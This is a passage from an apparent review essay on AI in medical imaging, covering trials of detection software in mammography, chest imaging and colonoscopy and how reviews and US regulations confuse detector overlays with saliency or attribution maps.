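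Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence the radiologists. They wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", although researchers usually treat such influence as a danger in reader studies. They expected radiologists to be less quick to recall a woman with a low score, which would reduce false alarms, and to look harder at an examination with a high score, which would reduce missed cancers. Both effects could come from the scores alone, without marks on the images.

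Lång and colleagues conclude that automation bias did not seem to do harm, because the share of false alarms stayed the same. This evidence is incomplete because single reading tends to reduce false alarms, which could have hidden an increase caused by the AI. The false-alarm rate also does not measure how many cancers radiologists dismissed because the software gave a low score. The later finding on interval cancers is better evidence, since many dismissed cancers would have been counted there. However, it is a net result, so cancers found with the AI's help can offset cancers missed because of it.

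Radiologists did not follow the software automatically. Over the whole trial, they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction.

Practice with the system may have mattered as well. The increase in cancers found was 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had become used to reading with AI and perhaps trusted it more. Chance could also explain the difference.

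Other breast screening studies used AI in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and AI-STREAM, which added AI support to single reading in South Korea. AI-STREAM found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. It was not randomized, but it comes closer than MASAI to measuring the effect of what a radiologist sees, because the AI did not replace a second reader. The review averages the effects from these two studies and MASAI but recommends against using the result because the three studies addressed different questions.

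In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI selected women for an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that women with negative mammograms but high AI risk who then had an MRI had a rate of "early detection failure" less than a fifth of that in the comparison group. This supports using a risk score to choose women for MRI, whether or not the software can also mark findings.

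### Nodules on chest X-rays

A trial of chest X-rays changed less of the surrounding care. In *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*, Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2023) randomized 10,476 people who came for health check-ups, 5,238 to each group. One of three experienced radiologists read each X-ray, with the AI's results in one group and without them in the other, so the AI did not determine how many radiologists read an X-ray.

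The software, made by Lunit, outputs heatmaps overlaid on suspicious nodules and a score from 0% to 100%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting*. *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* reports that the same product outlines the lesions it detects or marks them with a colour map. RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a 60-year-old woman with a faint spot in the right lung, which the software detected and scored at 81.1%. The radiologist reported it, a CT scan showed a 1.1 cm nodule, and a biopsy confirmed cancer.

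The main outcome was the number of people in whom the radiologist correctly reported a nodule large enough to need follow-up, as confirmed by CT. There were 31 such people in the AI group (0.59%) and 13 in the other group (0.25%), an odds ratio of 2.4 (confidence interval 1.3 to 4.7). Radiologists detected malignant nodules in eight people in the AI group and none in the other. Each group had 56 false referrals.

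The overlay and the score appeared together, so either could have contributed to the gain. A coloured patch can direct a radiologist to a faint nodule, but a radiologist who saw only "81.1%" might have searched the X-ray again and found the same spot. The numbers are also small, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

In a later trial of CT scans, both the software's marks and its measurements could have affected care. According to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, Hwang and colleagues randomized 911 adults in Seoul to CT readings with or without software that located, classified and measured nodules. ReachMD reports that radiologists detected more nodules with AI. They found nodules that count as positive on Lung-RADS, a standard scale for lung screening, in 16.9% of examinations with AI and 10.3% without it. They recommended a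 follow-up scan for 15.3% of people with AI and 7.4% without it. The software probably drew attention to some nodules that radiologists would otherwise have overlooked. Its measurements could also have contributed, because radiologists reported only nodules of at least 4 mm. A measurement of 4.1 mm instead of 3.9 mm could lead a radiologist to report a nodule they had already seen but would otherwise have left out. These results don't show whether the extra follow-up scans helped anyone.

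In *Lung Cancer Screening with Computer Aided Detection Chest Radiography* (2013), Mazzone, Obuchowski and colleagues randomized people at increased risk of lung cancer to a chest X-ray or to sham imaging, in which they went through the procedure but no image was taken. Radiologists read the real X-rays first without computer-aided detection and then with it. A difference between the two groups would reflect the effects of both the X-ray and the software.

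### Boxes in live colonoscopy video

Colonoscopy trials come closer to testing the mark itself. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one and can usually remove it during the same procedure. The software doesn't give the patient a risk score or sort patients beforehand, so it contributes almost nothing beyond the box and any accompanying alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians detect findings.

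In *Real-time automatic detection system increases colonoscopic polyp and adenoma detection rates* (2019), Wang, Berzin and colleagues randomized 1,058 patients to colonoscopy with or without polyp-detection software, which gave a visual alert and a sound when it detected a polyp. Doctors found at least one adenoma, the type of polyp most likely to become cancer, in 29.1% of patients with the software and 20.3% without it. Most of the additional adenomas were tiny, and the increase in larger ones was not statistically significant. The trial does not show that the alerts prevented cancer.

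Doctors may also look more carefully when they know that software is checking their work. To control for this, Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the real system with a sham one in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (2020), without telling the doctors which was in use. Among the 962 patients analyzed, doctors found adenomas in 34% with the real system and 28% with the sham. Knowing they were in an AI trial cannot explain the difference, because the doctors knew this in both groups.

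A polyp alert warns the doctor that there may be a polyp in view and marks the location with a box. A sound alone might be enough to make the doctor look again. The camera's view is narrow, so the box may add less to the warning than it would on a whole mammogram.

### A trial of an attribution map

None of these trials compared patients whose doctors saw an after-the-fact attribution map with patients whose doctors did not, though such a trial may exist elsewhere. The closest experiment described so far, by Jabbour and colleagues, was randomized but used written cases, so no patient's care depended on the answers.

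A trial in patients would have to give both groups of doctors the same classifier's score and add the map for only one. In breast screening, the trial would need about a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in cancers found with the map, or about 256,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a 10% increase. These figures assume that doctors find 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the score alone, the rate in MASAI's AI group. For comparison, CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives the planned size of the new English trial as nearly 700,000 women over three years. A trial could be much smaller if the finding were common, as adenomas are in colonoscopy.

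A positive result would justify showing the map. Researchers would still need to test the model itself to learn whether the map is faithful, because an unfaithful map can also help people, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical text system.

### Benefit without an explanation

MASAI's software showed radiologists how suspicious a mammogram was and where, without explaining why, and the screening still found more cancers with little more than half the readings. A screening programme can reasonably adopt the system on that evidence, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to do so. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) summarizes MASAI's results and calls for explainable AI so that radiologists can understand an algorithm's reasoning. Such understanding might help radiologists reject wrong advice, but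 the benefit in MASAI did not depend on it.

A trial alone shows a system's benefit only under the conditions tested. If a detector relies partly on some feature of the images from one type of machine, a trial on that machine would correctly measure the benefit, including any from this shortcut, but would not show that the benefit might disappear on another type. MASAI used one type of mammography machine and one AI system. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* adds that MASAI's radiologists had moderate to high experience.

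Software updates raise the same problem. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so researchers can run new versions of the algorithm on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This would show whether an update detects more or fewer cancers, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores and marks.

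## How reviews, products and regulators name the maps, and the errors that follow

Radiologists usually learn what a coloured region means from review articles and manufacturers' descriptions. In the United States, the regulator's category for a product determines whether the product may mark a location on the image. These sources classify the maps inconsistently, and some describe a model's own detections as explanations.

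### A warm patch on a chest CT

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the August 2026 review for practising radiologists, introduces saliency maps with an example. A radiologist opens an AI platform and sees a warm-coloured region on a chest CT "indicating where the algorithm detected a nodule". The review calls this region a saliency map and then explains Grad-CAM.

Whether the name "saliency map" fits depends on the software. A Grad-CAM map computed for a classifier would be a saliency map, but would not show where the algorithm detected anything. The example's wording fits a detector's output overlay better.

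The name matters because the review's advice depends on it. The review advises radiologists to check whether the model is using the correct region or using labels and artifacts. Radiologists cannot tell this from a detector's patch, even when it is accurately placed.

The review also warns that large disagreements between explanation methods are a cause for concern, such as when one highlights a lung mass and another the edge of the image. But both can be correct if the first is a detection and the second an attribution map, because the model may have found the mass partly by using something at the edge.

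### A mammography experiment missing from a review

Pesapane and colleagues searched five databases for mammography studies published between January 2015 and 15 January 2026 that used an explicit explanation method. Of the 14 studies they included, five only showed explanations that looked plausible, seven measured the explanations' quality on their own data, and two measured it on both their own data and data from elsewhere. None tested whether the explanations helped readers.

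At least one published reader experiment seems to meet their criteria but is not among the 14. Jungmann and colleagues published it in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2022, and it used mammograms and a working classifier's occlusion maps.

The search probably missed it. The search returned only 54 records, and Pesapane and colleagues report that during revision they added an eligible paper it had missed and removed a pathology paper they had included by mistake. They assessed 22 full reports, included 14 and give reasons for excluding seven, which leaves one unexplained.

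Two other mammography experiments are reasonable omissions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues drew their heatmaps by hand, so no model produced an explanation. The Milan study, which Pesapane also led, appeared in 2026, probably after the search had ended.

Where the review by Pesapane and colleagues says "none", it should say "very few", and elsewhere it does call such studies "uncommon". Including the experiment by Jungmann and colleagues would not have made attribution maps look better, since the map alone gave the radiologists no reliable benefit.

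The finding covers only explanation methods, which also makes it easy to misread. Several groups have tested detectors' marks on mammograms with radiologists, and the MASAI trial used such marks in ordinary screening. Someone who calls those marks saliency maps could wrongly cite the review as evidence that nobody has tested them.

The review merges the two kinds of map in its table entry for a lesion-detection study by Mellado and colleagues. The text gives pointing-game scores of 0.636 for maps based on the model's predictions and 0.560 for correlation maps, but the table combines them into a single range for "coarse correlation maps". A reader of the table alone would not learn that the higher score belongs to the prediction-based maps.

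### Segmentation overlays counted as explanations

Ud Din and colleagues sorted the methods in the 51 studies they reviewed into categories such as attribution-based, example-based (showing similar or altered images) and concept-based (showing clinically meaningful features). They had no category for a model's own detections, so they had to put any study that displayed those detections in another category.

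One such study took place in two California emergency departments in spring 2020. Ud Din and colleagues describe its display as Grad-CAM heatmaps, although they omit it from their own list of 20 Grad-CAM studies. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, explain that the colours came from a segmentation network and showed the probability of consolidation at each pixel, from 0% to 100%. The display was therefore an output overlay.

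The review also misreports the result. It states that the physicians did not change their diagnostic decisions, but Carlile and colleagues didn't measure this. They asked 45 physicians about the overlay and collected 202 responses. In 41 of these (20%), the physician reported that the overlay had contributed to a decision. Physicians cited the treatment plan in 12 of the 41, further tests in 11 and the final diagnosis in six. Several physicians reported ordering COVID-19 tests because of the AI, and some of the tests came back positive.

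These answers are weak evidence of benefit, because the survey was optional and there was no comparison group. They don't suggest that the physicians ignored the overlay, though, and they aren't evidence about Grad-CAM. Yet Ud Din and colleagues rate this study as one of only eight with a low risk of bias, and use it as real-world evidence that attribution maps don't change what clinicians do.

The review counts another of the eight, a fetal ultrasound study by Bashir and colleagues, as a success for concept-based explanations. Clinicians found its segmentations useful in 72.4% of cases. The label is defensible if the model first identifies anatomical structures and then bases its assessment on them. But the review counts one segmentation display against attribution maps and another in favour of concept-based explanations, so its conclusion that concept-based methods do more for clinical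 decisions depends partly on how it classified the two.

The review also lists 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions as positive, but not all of them can be counted as cases in which an explanation helped. One of its examples is the neurosurgery study by Jin and colleagues, where most of the gain came from the network's answer and not from the map, as Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere.

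*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) finds some form of explainability in only 18.8% of its studies. It also compares the Dice scores of predicted outlines in studies with and without explainability, so some studies that produced outlines were still counted as having no explanation. By that standard, the patch on the detected CT nodule would not be an explanation.

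### Products and US device categories

Manufacturers of detection software mostly describe it as finding abnormalities. Lunit does not claim in the brochure for its chest software that the marked regions explain a score. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation, describes Chest-CAD as software that identifies, categorizes and highlights suspicious regions on chest X-rays. The manufacturer tested Chest-CAD by having 24 readers interpret 238 cases with and without it.

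US rules categorize radiology software by intended use. Four of these categories cover most systems that help clinicians find or judge disease.

| Category | What the software is for | Marks on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Directing attention to possible abnormalities | Allowed, and central to its purpose |
| Diagnosis | Characterizing lesions as suspicious for cancer | Neither required nor forbidden |
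| Detection and diagnosis | Detecting, localizing and characterizing findings | Allowed, since localizing is part of its purpose |
| Triage and notification | Alerting clinicians to urgent images | Not allowed |

The detection rule, which FindLaw reproduces, covers software that marks, highlights or "in any other manner" directs attention to parts of an image. Innolitics' *QDQ · Radiological Computer Assisted Detection/Diagnosis Software For Lesions Suspicious For Cancer* defines the combined detection and diagnosis category. Under the triage rule, also reproduced by FindLaw, the device does not mark, highlight or direct attention to a specific location. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adds in its own entry that triage software gives no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification.

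Triage software may compute the locations of suspicious regions even if it shows no marks on the screen. Innolitics describes a mammography product that analyses images for such regions but flags only the whole examination, so that a radiologist can read it sooner.

A product's category indicates which test its marks should pass, but not how the software produces them. A Grad-CAM patch that points to a possible nodule seems to fit the detection rule as well as a detector's box does. If a manufacturer sells a coloured region as a way of finding nodules, the region should fall on nodules, whatever method produced it. The documents for an Overjet dental product, which the FDA (2023) placed in the detection category, describe a suitable reference for such a test, namely the answers that three root-canal specialists agreed were correct for the test images.

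The ban on marks in triage software also applies to attribution maps, because a patch of colour directs attention to a location whatever it is meant to explain. Triage software for pneumothorax therefore could not use a map to show a radiologist that a chest drain had triggered its alert. The hospital would have to find this out by comparing alerts for patients with and without drains.

### Whether regulators require an explanation

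None of the four definitions calls for a map that explains a score, and neither do the detailed requirements for diagnostic software in the federal rule *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR). Manufacturers must describe the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and its limitations. They must also show that the software improves readers' performance and test it on enough patients from important subgroups, such as those imaged on different equipment.

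Subgroup tests can expose a shortcut without any map. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that mammography models trained on images from one manufacturer's machines have learned features specific to that manufacturer and performed worse on other equipment. Reporting results separately for each type of machine would reveal the drop. An attribution map might not, because a difference in contrast or noise can affect the whole image, leaving no single place to highlight.

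The brain tumour review nevertheless states that "regulators now expect such interpretability". Ud Din and colleagues likewise write that regulations increasingly mandate explainability. Regulators do expect manufacturers to provide information about their products. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, US, Canadian and British regulators issued joint principles in June 2024, in which they ask for a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, where appropriate, information about the model. The principles are not binding.

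The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output. A postponement in July 2026 delayed these obligations for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. The Act's individual right to an explanation of a specific decision does not cover medical devices. Stating clearly that red areas are pixels a segmentation model scored above 0.5 would help a radiologist interpret the output without Grad-CAM.

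### Crediting attribution maps with a detector's results

If radiologists call a detector's patch a saliency map, they may take the detector's results as evidence for saliency maps in general. Under the definition in the August 2026 review, for example, Nam and colleagues' randomized trial of Lunit's nodule-detection software counts as a trial of saliency maps. A hospital might then expect a similar benefit from adding Grad-CAM to a pneumonia classifier, which the trial did not test.

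None of the reviews discussed here makes exactly this mistake, but Ud Din and colleagues make a related one. They count the improvement that Jungmann and colleagues found as a success of attribution maps, although the map alone did not produce it.

An accurate attribution map could help radiologists find nodules much as a detector does, but we can't predict from a detector's success which areas another system's map will highlight.

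### Dismissing a detector because Grad-CAM localizes poorly

The opposite error is to distrust a detector's marks because of studies of Grad-CAM. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls the patch on a detected nodule a saliency map, and later warns that saliency maps don't always localize lesions accurately, citing the low pointing-game scores that Cerekci and colleagues found on mammograms. The review doesn't tell radiologists to dismiss detection marks, but a reader who combines the two passages could easily do so.

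Those scores come from a classifier trained without lesion positions, so a detector's marks must be tested separately. Suppose a CT product marks 90 of 100 nodules and puts one false mark on every second scan. These figures help a radiologist decide how much to rely on its marks, and a Grad-CAM score from mammography does not help with that decision.

Pesapane and colleagues cite the same scores but correctly apply them only to "generic saliency overlays". If a CT product did use Grad-CAM to point out nodules, poor localization would be a fair objection, but tests on CT would be needed to measure the problem, since Grad-CAM did much better in one lung CT study than on mammograms.

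### Treating a highlighted lesion as proof of sound reasoning

*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies* (2025) says that AI systems for COVID-19 imaging have "excellent interpretability" because they visualize critical lesion regions, and concludes that they therefore give clinicians reliable support.

A map can highlight a lesion even when the network did not rely on the lesion alone. The attribution method may have picked out the lesion's edges whether or not the network used them, or the network may have used the lesion together with a shortcut. According to the August 2026 radiology review, COVID-19 models have relied on signs of portable imaging and on features specific to one hospital. Such signs can be spread thinly across the whole image, so a map could still be brightest on the diseased lung.

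A correctly placed output overlay doesn't prove that the model's reasoning is sound either, because a segmentation model can also use a chest drain as a clue.

Researchers often show the map without evaluating it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (2026) found that only 17 of 387 studies reported any evaluation of their explanations. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) found some form of validation in 193 of 371 studies. Of these, 104 relied on experts or users, and only ten on quantitative metrics. Experts can judge whether a map looks plausible, but they can't tell by looking at it whether it is faithful to the model.

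Clinicians make the same inference. Three of the four radiologists in the study by Jungmann and colleagues valued the heatmap as a check on the algorithm's quality. The radiologists also came to see it as a good measure of a prediction's quality. The study did not test whether plausible maps accompanied correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so this confidence may have been misplaced.

### Treating an uncoloured area as one the model ignored

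In one passage, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* says that attribution maps indicate "where the model looked". The phrase suggests that the model used no other part of the image. A radiologist could naturally draw that conclusion, although none of the documents discussed here states it outright.

A convolutional network normally processes the whole image, so an uncoloured area can still affect the score. Suppose a classifier for heart failure lowers its score when the bases of the lungs are clear. Grad-CAM removes negative values, so a radiologist trying to understand why the score was low would see no colour on the lung bases.

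On an output overlay, an unmarked area can contain a lesion that scored too low to display, or a problem the software is not designed to detect. Lunit's brochure lists 12 findings, including nodules, pneumothorax and fractures. A misplaced breathing tube is not on the list, so the absence of a mark is no evidence that the tube is in the right place. According to the brochure, the software should support a clinician's full review, not replace it.

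This error can lead radiologists to dismiss a cancer, as seems to have happened with the British screening readers.

### Whether the origin of a patch matters to readers

The best counterargument is that radiologists respond to a coloured patch whatever its origin. The patch attracts attention and makes advice more persuasive whether it comes from a detector, from Grad-CAM or from a researcher who drew it. If so, the terminology matters to engineers but hardly affects how radiologists read scans.

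Much of the evidence on attention and automation bias supports this. Physicians agreed with advice more often when Gaube and colleagues added arrows, although no AI had produced the advice or the arrows. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time across all the explanation formats tested. In another, with 16 clinicians, the colouring and level of detail of class activation maps affected accuracy. According to the August 2026 radiology review, a heatmap's opacity and position on the screen can also change how a clinician responds, however accurate the map is. Designers can therefore learn a good deal about colour, size and timing from studies of any kind of highlighted patch.

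A map's origin still matters indirectly when the map is used to direct a radiologist's attention. A highlighted patch can help the radiologist find a nodule only if it is on or near the nodule, and how often that happens depends on the method that produced the map.

The reply fails when the radiologist has to judge whether the model is right. Suppose a chest X-ray has a high pneumonia score and a red patch on the collarbone. If the patch is a detector's output, the detector has marked pneumonia in a bone, and the radiologist can dismiss the mark as a false alarm. If the patch comes from an attribution map, the classifier may have used something at the collarbone to produce the score, or the map may be wrong, but neither means that the classifier located pneumonia there. The score is then doubtful evidence, but the patient may still have pneumonia, so the radiologist has to examine the lungs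 without relying on the score.

If the patch is on a cloudy area of lung instead, a detector's output is a specific proposed finding for the radiologist to confirm or reject, whereas an attribution map suggests only that this area raised the score.

With a short label such as "detected region" or "area that raised the score", the radiologist would know which of these judgements to make, but that might not be enough. In an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. None of the experiments described so far tested whether such a label changes what readers do.
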